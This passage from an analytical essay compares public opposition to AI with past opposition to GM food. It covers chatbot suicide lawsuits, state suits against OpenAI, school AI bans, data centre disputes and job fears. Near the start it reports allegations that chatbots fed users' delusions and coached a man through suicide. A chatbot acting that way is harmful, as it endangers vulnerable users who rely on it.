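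Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for negligence and wrongful death in August 2025. Seven more families sued OpenAI that November, and in February 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusion and then coached him through suicide. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

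In October 2025, Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' lawsuits. A settlement does not determine whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

### What is known about cause

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from news reports. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed such reports and found that they focused on the worst outcomes, especially suicides of young people, and that 51 of the 60 articles with usable data included calls for regulation. In *AI chatbots and mental health* (Open Forum), the team writes that the study covered 71 articles on 36 cases and that journalists often blamed the AI on limited evidence. The team explained in Stuff (2026) that only one case came with clinical or police records. Reporters often had only chat transcripts.

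A transcript showing that a chatbot encouraged someone is reason enough to criticise its maker, but it doesn't establish what the person would have done without that encouragement. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that the firearm mattered more than the dialogue in Setzer's case.

Large numbers don't settle the question either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warned that the figure was uncertain. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a random group of 800 million people would include well over two million with that illness alone. At the world's average suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, a group that size would have some 70,000 suicides a year with or without chatbots. Even a long list of people who used ChatGPT and then died by suicide can't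 show that it raised the rate. These figures don't show that chatbots are harmless, since a real increase could easily go unnoticed among numbers this large.

Reports from clinicians are better evidence than press stories. In Danish psychiatric notes, chatbot use appeared to harm 38 patients, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises *New York Times* interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative. One forensic psychiatrist, who had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in the previous year, thought chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them.

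Individual cases rarely have a single obvious cause. A 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis became delusional while taking prescription stimulants, sleeping badly and spending long sessions with a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital, but the delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and resumed using both the stimulants and the chatbot.

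Chatbots have probably reinforced delusions in some vulnerable people. Nobody has shown that they make psychosis or suicide more common in the population as a whole. Researchers could test this by comparing rates among users before and after a company changed how its chatbot responds to people in distress.

### The states sue

The states' suits depend less on that question. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, seven with Republican attorneys general and one, Arizona, with a Democrat, Kris Mayes. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children, and they want penalties and changes to how it treats young users. A state that sues over deception generally has to show that a company misled consumers, which is much easier than showing that a chatbot caused a death. No court has yet ruled on the claims.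 Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that "no system is perfect" and that it has introduced protections for younger users.

Some of what the state attorneys general demand from OpenAI has little to do with children. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a proposal to restrict the company's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes one complaint's reference to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The attorneys general have put worries about controlling AI into consumer protection suits, where harm to children makes them easier for a jury to follow.

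### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, worth $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8–9 million a month and blamed the price of computing power and AI talent as well as legal expenses. Lawsuits were therefore only part of the reason for the bankruptcy, though campaigners could easily present it as a victory for the families.

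The bankruptcy then caused a new dispute over what children had told the chatbots. The company's assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. On 2 December the company announced a buyer, which would pay $24.7 million in cash and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. A judge still has to approve the deal.

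### The school bans

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced restrictions on students' use of AI on 2 September 2026. New York's one-year moratorium on generative AI covers nearly 600,000 children, from nursery age to 8th grade (about age 14), and the city also bars companion chatbots in every grade (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The Los Angeles moratorium covers students of all ages, but only on the district's own devices. According to Blume's *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026), senior administrators adopted it without a school board vote, and some board members first heard of it at a public meeting.

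Both districts had banned ChatGPT around the start of 2023 and softened their position within months. Parents' groups were much better organised this time. New York had proposed looser rules in March but withdrew them after a backlash (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

Officials in New York mostly stressed loss of ability. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and that the only studies he had seen showing benefits for younger pupils came from companies that stood to profit. There is little evidence either way. Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the recent ones were in higher education. Students who used AI to produce their work often learned less. Those who used it for explanations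 or feedback sometimes learned more, but not always.

One study in the review compared written and graph-based problems on an American mathematics platform. Written problems are easier to paste into a chatbot than graph-based ones. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the written problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on those than on the graph problems. The comparison is persuasive because the same students tackled both kinds, although they included older students as well as schoolchildren.

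The moratoriums are therefore precautions, and they will hold pupils back if AI tutoring works. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, said in Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones miss out. New York will also switch off the AI features in about 38 educational products, and drop any product where that is impossible. A few officials can thus put pressure on software suppliers, much as a few supermarket chains did on grain traders.

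### What parents worry about

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Among parents, 52% worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship with one. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the survey came before the news of Raine's death, so the figures may have risen since. In the whole sample, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

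Parents are also more pessimistic about AI than their children. Common Sense Media (2026), an American children's advocacy group, surveyed European families and found that 59% of teenagers expected AI to help society in the long term, compared with 40% of parents. At least 84% of parents expressed concern about each risk on the list, so the survey can't show which one worries them most.

### AI as a source of cures

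Supporters of AI point to its potential health benefits. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

Americans have been more hopeful about medicine than about most other uses of AI. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 44% expected AI to improve medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 24% for schools. In June 2025, 66% told Pew that AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, a blog post about the Seismic survey, says that healthcare was the only issue on which people did not expect AI to make things worse.

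In December 2022, 60% of Americans told Pew that they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The survey came only weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opinion may have changed since. Opinion on other subjects has become more negative. In March 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to make education worse, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*.

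Cures found with AI's help may improve its reputation less than its supporters hope. In 1999, Europeans' approval of medical biotechnology did not carry over to GM food. Patients will probably judge a drug that AI helped to discover as they would any other drug, as diabetics did with genetically engineered insulin, but they may still not want a chatbot in a child's bedroom.

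## Nature: tampering, disgust and environmental damage

People who called GM food unsafe often called it unnatural as well, and that word covers two different objections. A shopper who sees nature as a moral order may think that scientists shouldn't move genes between species, whatever the consequences. A birdwatcher who sees nature as an environment that people can damage may not mind the technique but fear that farmers who grow the crops will wipe out the weeds and insects that birds eat.

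*Bioengineering microbial communities*, an article on attitudes to engineered microbes, similarly separates "instrumental" concerns, which are about risks and benefits, from "ideational" ones. It also reports that people define "natural" mainly by what is absent, such as additives, pollution and human interference. That definition makes every technology unnatural, including many that nobody minds, so it can't explain why people object to only some technologies as unnatural.

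Moral and environmental objections to GM food were both common in a 2003 survey of 469 members of the Swedish public, reported in *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (Sjöberg, 2004). About 39% agreed that gene modification was morally unacceptable, and about 37% agreed that growing GM crops would damage the environment. The environmental question depends on evidence and the moral one does not, and more people were undecided about the environmental damage (45%) than about the morality (34%).

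### Tampering with nature

The psychometric studies of the 1970s asked people whether a hazard was new, dreaded or fatal, but not whether it was unnatural. Sjöberg thought this was a serious omission. In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) he reports two large surveys, on nuclear waste and on a nuclear disaster like Chernobyl. People who thought the technology tampered with nature saw much more risk in it. This belief predicted their risk ratings better than the traditional qualities did, and adding those qualities improved the prediction little or not at all.

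In the gene technology survey, Sjöberg used five qualities together to predict how risky people thought GM food was. The weights below are standardised, which means that the qualities and the risk ratings are both measured in standard deviations.

| Quality | Risk to oneself | Risk to people in general |
|---|---|---|
| Dread, measured only as an emotion | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Newness | −0.03 | −0.08 |
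| Interference with nature | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Immorality of the risk | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Severity of the consequences | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Variation explained | 24.7% | 30.5% |

Sjöberg concludes that dread and newness explain almost nothing. That is true of dread as he measured it, but Slovic's version also includes whether a hazard is catastrophic and fatal. Sjöberg put those judgments under "severity of the consequences", which kept a fair-sized weight. The table therefore shows that the emotion adds little after accounting for how bad people think the consequences would be and how wrong they think it is to run the risk. It doesn't show that people ignore the prospect of catastrophe.

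Interference with nature had a smaller weight than immorality, probably because the two overlap, but it was better at predicting what people would buy. People who thought GM food interfered with nature were less willing to eat it (a weight of −0.16), even after Sjöberg accounted for a dozen other factors. Expected benefit had more than twice the weight, at 0.44.

Sjöberg also surveyed 49 gene technology experts. They saw much less risk in GM food than the public did, a gap of 1.40 standard deviations. The widest gap on any of his measures, 1.73, was over whether GM food interfered with nature. Experts who try to close the gap by talking about safety may be addressing the smaller disagreement.

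However, calling a technology "tampering with nature" may be just another way of disapproving of it. Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2021) reviewed the research in *Tampering with Nature* and found that the idea often predicts attitudes strongly but has had very little systematic study and no clear definition. Sjöberg himself argues that dread is probably a result of seeing a technology as risky, not a cause. The same could be true of tampering, and his surveys can't rule it out.

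*Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) reports a 1999 survey of Swedes, who were very positive about computers. Sjöberg thought information technology was unlikely to become stigmatised as nuclear power had been, partly because people saw it as irreplaceable. But in his later data on GM food, where a shopper can buy ordinary soya instead, whether people thought the technology replaceable had practically no weight (0.02) in predicting whether they wanted it used more or less, once he controlled for how risky, moral and useful they thought it was.

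AI can now do things that strike people as unnatural, which word processors never did. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked Americans to judge 100 uses of AI and found that perceived unnaturalness, risk, benefit, dishonesty and reduced accountability predicted how acceptable they thought each use was. Together these five qualities explained over 90% of the differences in acceptability between uses, though that figure comes from averages across many people, which are more consistent than individual judgments.

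### Absolute opposition to GM food

Some opponents say that no evidence would change their minds. In the summer of 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed an online sample of Americans that matched the population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 people who passed two attention checks.

Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including "I do not oppose this" and a statement that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers classified opponents who agreed with this prohibition as absolutists. After they removed 56 people who contradicted themselves, 64% of the remaining 803 were opposed, and 71% of those opponents were absolutists. Absolutists therefore made up 46% of the 803.

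Psychologists call a value of this kind "sacred" or "protected", because the people who hold it refuse to trade it for money or other benefits. Many people feel this way about selling human organs. When a preference about a technology turns into a matter of right and wrong, researchers say people have moralized it.

Scott and colleagues thought disgust was behind much of the absolutism. They described people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asked participants to rate their disgust and anger from 1 to 9. Supporters of genetic engineering averaged 2.6 for disgust, ordinary opponents 4.4 and absolutists 5.5. Absolutists were no angrier than ordinary opponents once the researchers controlled for disgust. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted in general, which is harder to explain as a by-product of disliking GM food.

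The researchers asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, to check whether any strong moral objection would show the same pattern. In that case anger, not disgust, separated the absolutists from the other opponents.

The dolphin question also suggests that surveys can easily elicit absolutist answers. Of the people who opposed killing dolphins, 77% were absolutists, slightly more than among opponents of GM food. I doubt that three-quarters of the dolphin group had settled on a rule about fishing nets that no benefit could override.

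Scott and colleagues are unsure how firm the absolutism is. They note that many packaged and prepared foods in the United States contain GM maize or soya, so many opponents probably eat it. In a pilot study, they showed some people ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries, before asking the absolutism questions. In this group 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first. The researchers interpreted this as no reliable change. But the analysis included only 337 people. Assuming the two groups were of similar size, the result is consistent with anything from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 16, which would be a large effect for a few minutes' reading.

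Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions on GM food less strongly than perceived risk did, with a standardised weight of 0.12 against 0.55. The researchers reply that disgust probably makes people see more risk, so part of its effect is counted under perceived risk. Including that part raises the effect of disgust to 0.34, which is still smaller. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein focused on harm in their published reply, and its title claims that harm predicts moral judgment 30 times better than disgust.

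Opposition in the 2013 survey was almost unrelated to whether respondents were liberal or conservative. Scott and colleagues suspect that liberals value nature because they feel connected to it, and conservatives because they see it as God's creation, which scientists have no right to alter. An argument from nature can therefore appeal to both groups.

### Disgust or fear

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) argue in *What lies beneath?* that Scott and colleagues misidentified the emotion. People call almost anything they dislike "disgusting", including queue-jumping and tax fraud, so a high rating on a disgust scale need not mean that the respondent feels sick.

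They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to imagine seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or seeing a cockroach, in two sessions three weeks apart. In one session the students rated how disgusting each event was. In the other they rated particular reactions, such as nausea, gagging, feeling "creeped out" and wanting to run away. Three weeks after the second session they answered a survey that appeared to be about politics, which included the absolutist statement on GM food. The delays made it hard for students to guess what the researchers were looking for. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with absolute opposition.

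| Measure | Correlation with absolute opposition to GM food |
|---|---|
| "Disgusting" | 0.25 |
| Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite | 0.03 |
| Feeling "creeped out" | 0.25 |
| Crawling skin, wanting to shake something off | 0.18 |
| Wanting to run away | 0.00 |
| Belief in traditional values | 0.29 |
| Belief in moral purity | 0.35 |

The word "disgusting" predicted opposition to GM food, as Scott and colleagues had found. Feeling creeped out also predicted opposition, but feeling queasy did not. Royzman and colleagues treat feeling creeped out as a kind of fear, the unease people feel when they can't tell whether something is a threat. The students who were absolutely opposed to GM food also tended to oppose nuclear power and stem cell research, which don't involve eating anything.

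This is a good argument against disgust in the strict sense, but a weaker one for fear. Wanting to run away is the more obvious sign of fear, and it had no relationship with opposition. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people. The best predictor in the table was the score on the standard moral purity questionnaire, not a feeling. That questionnaire asks people, among other things, whether they would call some acts wrong because they are unnatural, so its success may reflect the earlier finding about tampering.

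If Royzman and colleagues are right that creepiness is enough, AI should be able to provoke the same reaction as GM food, because something that talks like a person but isn't one is very creepy. AI would be much less likely to provoke that reaction if it required disgust in the strict sense, since people don't eat AI.

### The moralization of AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, applies to AI the questions that Scott and colleagues had asked about GM food. The researchers first searched American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language and compared headlines about AI with those about GM organisms and vaccines. According to their summary, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title, AI ranked above both other technologies across 69,890 headlines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release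 in late 2022. The paper's abstract more cautiously describes the levels as comparable. The headlines show how editors write about AI, which may differ from how readers see it.

In surveys of representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% opposed AI, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would object however beneficial or safe it proved, that the amount of use made no difference, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. Scott and colleagues looked for the same three signs of absolutism.

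At most 44% of the sample could be absolutists about even the least popular use, since that is the share who opposed it, compared with the 46% who were absolutely opposed to genetic engineering in 2013. For most uses the share must be far lower. An earlier version of the paper also found the pattern for only three of the four uses it tested: AI art, AI companions and AI in law, but not chatbots, the one most people had probably tried.

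Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then used a form of factor analysis to test whether people judged each use of AI separately. A single underlying score fitted the answers best, so someone with a moral objection to AI art was likely to have one to AI lawyers too. The researchers take this as evidence of one general moral feeling about AI, which people then justify with whatever practical arguments are available. Most moralizers did give practical reasons when asked to explain their views.

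These answers also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later to do a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. A one-standard-deviation increase in moralization was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use, which suggests that the survey answers were at least partly sincere.

### Intuition or principle?

The summary that Marginal Revolution quotes concludes that people who give one poor reason after another for opposing AI are feeling rather than thinking. I don't think the evidence supports that conclusion, because a gut reaction and a considered principle could lead to the same answer to the central question.

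Suppose an illustrator believes that nobody should copy an artist's work without permission, and a company has trained an image generator on her drawings without asking. When a survey asks whether AI art should be banned even if its benefits are great and its risks small, she says yes, because she objects to the copying itself. Most people reason this way about reading someone else's diary. Philosophers call such principles deontological, meaning that an act is wrong if it breaks a duty, whatever the consequences. Another person might find AI pictures creepy without being able to say why, and give the same answer.

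The single underlying score doesn't separate them either. Someone who believes machines shouldn't stand in for people in matters that call for human judgment or affection will object to AI art, AI lawyers and AI lovers alike, and so will someone who distrusts the companies. Persistence over 573 days doesn't settle it, since principles last at least as long as feelings.

A third kind of person may not accept the question's premise. Asked to imagine that AI is safe and beneficial, they may still think that it won't be and answer accordingly. This would also explain why moralizers talk about practical harms when asked for their reasons, since those might be their real reasons.

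A better test would change the feature that people say is wrong. Researchers could tell the illustrator that the company had asked every artist for permission and paid them all. If she dropped her objection, it was based on a principle about consent. If she kept it and found a new reason, it would seem more likely to come from intuition. In the studies of moral judgment that Scott and colleagues cite, people still condemn sex between siblings after the researcher has ruled out every harm they mention. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on objections to AI.

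In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is. Her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, stresses in his introduction to the essay that the people who moralize AI are a minority, even if a loud one.

### Moral messages

Campaigning can spread moralization, whatever its source. Rabia Kodapanakkal, Mark Brandt and colleagues tested this in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), in three experiments with about 4,750 American adults in total. Some participants read messages arguing that either crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms were morally wrong. Others read practical arguments against them, such as cost, and a control group read neither.

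Moral and practical messages both turned people against the technology. The moral messages also made people more likely to see the issue as one of right and wrong, and less willing to compromise. The practical messages made people less likely to see it that way. Campaigners therefore have a reason to use moral language if they want a ban, but to avoid it if they want negotiated rules. The experiments measured reactions soon after people read the messages, so it is unclear how long the hardening lasts. In real life, people also usually hear counterarguments.

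Few of the participants had strong feelings about the technologies they were judging. A moral message probably has less effect on people who have already heard it many times.

### Why people oppose data centres

Most environmental objections to AI concern data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run the models. They use a great deal of electricity, and many use water for cooling. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 7% were strongly in favour. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never risen above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

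In April Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the remaining answers. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

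Very few people seem to oppose data centres because they think building a mind violates nature. The angling club in the first section is much more typical than its member who objected to the whole idea.

People don't always know or give their real reasons, so Gallup's comparisons between groups are also useful. Among people who worry about the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, against 52% of those who don't. Worry about energy supplies made a much smaller difference (73% against 65%). Environmental concern clearly matters, but half of those without it were also opposed, and some of them would probably object to any big industrial building nearby. Cultural theory would predict the most hostility from egalitarians, who see nature as fragile. Democrats were indeed more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56% to 39%), but majorities of both parties were against.

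Opposition to data centres seems to be growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%, so the change in opinion over those four months was mostly about the data centres themselves.

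In March, Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg found 49%. Nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side. If Annenberg's survey offered a neutral answer, that alone could explain much of the gap, as it seems to in polls about AI in general. The 12-point rise is more reliable than either level because the same pollster measured opposition both times.

### Water and electricity

The claim about water is much weaker for the country as a whole than for some towns. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023, roughly what the country's public water systems take in over half a day. Power stations used roughly 12 times as much water to generate the data centres' electricity, mostly out of sight of people living near the data centres. The estimates cover every kind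 of data centre, including those that store e-mail and films.

Estimates of how much water a chatbot uses to answer one question vary widely. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-3, an early language model, used 10 to 50 millilitres for each medium-length answer. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. Better chips and smaller models explain some of the difference, but Google also left out the water that power stations use. Google's figure is for a short exchange, and an AI agent that works on a task for several hours uses far more.

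National averages can hide heavy local water use, though. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city gave up a court fight to keep the figures from a newspaper, *The Oregonian*. Someone who read about The Dalles could reasonably worry about a data centre in another dry county.

The claim about electricity is better supported. The same Berkeley report estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Servers with the specialised chips that AI relies on used about 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 and more than 40 in 2023, when all data centres used 176. The 2023 figures are now three years old, and companies have built a great deal since. The damage to the climate depends on what generates the power, so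 the same data centre could be fairly clean in one state and very dirty in another.

Data centres can also reduce one of these problems by making the other worse. Evaporative cooling uses more water but less electricity than a sealed system that relies on air. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre called Project Blue after protests about water in the desert. The developer then proposed a design that needed hardly any water for cooling but more electricity. Many residents who had objected to the water use still opposed the project.

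### Cancellations and moratoria

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition helped block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that it helped delay. These totals are rough because developers often propose the same building in several places, and a project that fails in one county can go ahead in another. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area.

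Some local governments have temporarily stopped approving data centres. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after a developer proposed a large site near the city's drinking-water wells. American towns and counties usually impose these bans using land-use powers granted by the state, so a state legislature can restrict them. The federal constitution is less of an obstacle. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, although a ban with no end date would be harder to defend.

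In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted for a statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She objected that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which had lost its main employer when the mill closed.

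## Class: who gains and who pays

Governor Mills objected to the Maine moratorium because it would hurt a town that needed the work. People who use the class frame also ask who loses from a technology itself, and they argue that a few powerful people gain while everyone else bears the cost through lost wages, higher prices or, in many complaints about data centres, bigger electricity bills.

The class frame is a claim about who gains and who loses from AI, and a person can believe it without expecting to lose anything. A retired judge with a secure pension may think that AI companies are growing rich on other people's work. A translator who is losing customers to software may worry about her rent and blame nobody. She adopts the class frame when she concludes that the software's owners are taking what she used to earn. She is then likely to favor a tax on the owners or a share of the profits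 over retraining. A poll that asks whether AI will destroy jobs records her worry in either case but can't show whether she blames anyone.

### Who owns the seed

For most of history, farmers kept part of each harvest to sow the following year. Hybrid maize weakened this habit long before genetic engineering, because its offspring yield less and farmers have to buy new seed. Patents restricted it further. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let a scientist patent a bacterium, and companies later patented engineered genes and plants. Monsanto made soybean farmers sign a contract promising not to replant what they grew. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, tried to get round this by buying cheap mixed soybeans from a grain dealer, planting them and saving seed from the plants that survived Monsanto's herbicide. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had infringed the company's patent.

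The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), trace the campaign against GM crops to a small network of activists in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of them had worked on farming and development in poor countries. Years before GM food reached the shops, they saw biotechnology as a way for a few chemical companies to control seeds and make farmers dependent on them. Later campaigners' best-known targets included a method for making seeds sterile, which they named "Terminator". Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell it, and no company has.

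The complaint about concentration has held up well. After a series of mergers that ended in 2018, four companies sold about half of the world's commercial seed. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture calculated that seed prices for crops grown mostly from GM varieties in the US rose by 463% between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose by 56%. Some of the increase in seed prices paid for better seed.

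The claim that farmers lose is much weaker. The economists José Falck-Zepeda, Greg Traxler and Robert Nelson estimated who gained from insect-resistant cotton in 1996, its first year on American farms. Farmers received 59% of the gain, Monsanto 21%, American consumers 9% and the main seed company 5%, with the rest going abroad. A 2014 review by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim covered 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger increases in poor countries than in rich ones. A farmer can profit from a seed and still resent having only a few companies to buy it from. European shoppers who objected to GM soya had less benefit to weigh against their doubts, since consumers got only a small share of the gain even in the cotton estimate.

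### Golden Rice

Nobody has tested whether people would still object to AI art if researchers removed the feature they object to. Golden Rice comes close to such a test for genetically modified crops. Ingo Potrykus, a plant scientist in Zurich, and Peter Beyer, a biologist in Freiburg, gave rice the genes to make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries. Public funders and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the research, and the two scientists published it in 2000.

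Patents were an obstacle even for golden rice. A review in 2000 found that as many as 70 patents, belonging to 32 owners, might cover it. The inventors gave the commercial rights to the company that became Syngenta, which helped clear the patents for humanitarian use. Farmers earning less than $10,000 a year would pay no fee and could replant their own seed.

Greenpeace, which opposed Golden Rice, calculated in 2001 that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of the cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. By 2005 Syngenta's scientists had a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, but Greenpeace still opposed it. Protesters tore up a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippine government approved commercial growing in 2021, but the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit in 2024 because it was not satisfied that the rice was safe. Greenpeace had brought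 the case with MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists.

Corporate profit therefore can't have been the whole objection to GM crops. Some of the opposition to Golden Rice came from fears about health and nature, which free seed doesn't address. But the class frame also survived, as critics called the rice a Trojan horse, a charitable crop that would open the market to profitable ones, and could cite Syngenta's commercial rights as evidence. They also argued that people lack vitamin A because they are too poor to eat much besides rice, so they need land or better wages. Waiving a fee doesn't answer that argument, although the rice could help children who are going blind in the meantime.

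The Golden Rice case offers little evidence about the people who would have eaten the rice, because campaign groups and courts dominated the dispute. It is also poor evidence that activists kept a finished crop from the poor for twenty years. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the rice's development in the Philippines, concluded that activists were not mainly to blame for the delay. Early versions yielded less than the varieties farmers were already growing.

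### Fear for jobs

Many more people worry about AI and jobs than ever worried about seed patents. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. The increase was larger among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and they are now as likely to expect job losses as people aged 30 to 64. A 12-point rise would be unlikely to occur by chance even if each survey had included only 500 people under 30.

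Concern about AI in general has also kept rising among adults under 30, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited. Among people over 30, concern rose mostly between 2021 and 2023. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of Generation Z in which the share who felt excited about AI had fallen from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%. Anger is a better sign of the class frame than worry, since people are usually angry at someone.

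AI experts are far more optimistic than the public. The same article cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs. The experts may well understand the technology better, but they also have unusually good prospects in it, which people who already see AI as a class issue will notice.

### Other people's jobs

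Many workers expect AI to affect other workers more than themselves. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, analysed a Pew survey of employed Americans from December 2022. Nearly three in four expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, but little more than a third expected a major impact on themselves.

Ford measures how closely the two beliefs go together with a "translation rate":

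expects a major personal impact = (translation rate × expects a major impact on workers generally) + effects of age, income, industry and so on

Each expectation is coded as 1 if the worker holds it and 0 if not. The translation rate is the difference in personal expectation between workers who expect a major impact on workers generally and similar workers who don't.

| Share expecting a major impact on themselves | Light users of AI | Heavy users of AI |
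|---|---|---|
| Those who expect no major impact on workers generally | 9% | 9% |
| Those who expect a major impact on workers generally | 49% | 59% |
| Translation rate | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Ford points out that people may not be thinking wishfully when they expect AI to have a major impact on workers but not on themselves. Suppose AI is going to transform a third of all jobs and everyone knows which ones. Everyone would then be right to say that the impact on workers will be major, but only a third would be right to say so about themselves.

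Ford's preferred explanation for the difference between light and heavy users is that using AI makes the risk to oneself feel real. He adds that the figures show an association, and would measure the effect of heavy use only if the two groups were alike in every relevant way the survey didn't record. Workers who already expected AI to threaten their own jobs may have used it more for that reason. Heavy users may also have jobs that AI is more likely to affect, and the survey's industry categories are too broad to rule this out.

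Two other problems look at least as serious. Pew asked about a "major" impact, and a worker who was pleased that AI might double her output could have said yes, but Ford calls the answers concern. The survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, yet 35% of the workers in his sample counted as heavy users. Hardly any of them could have been using chatbots several times a day by then, so the question must have captured more ordinary encounters with AI, such as recommendations and voice assistants.

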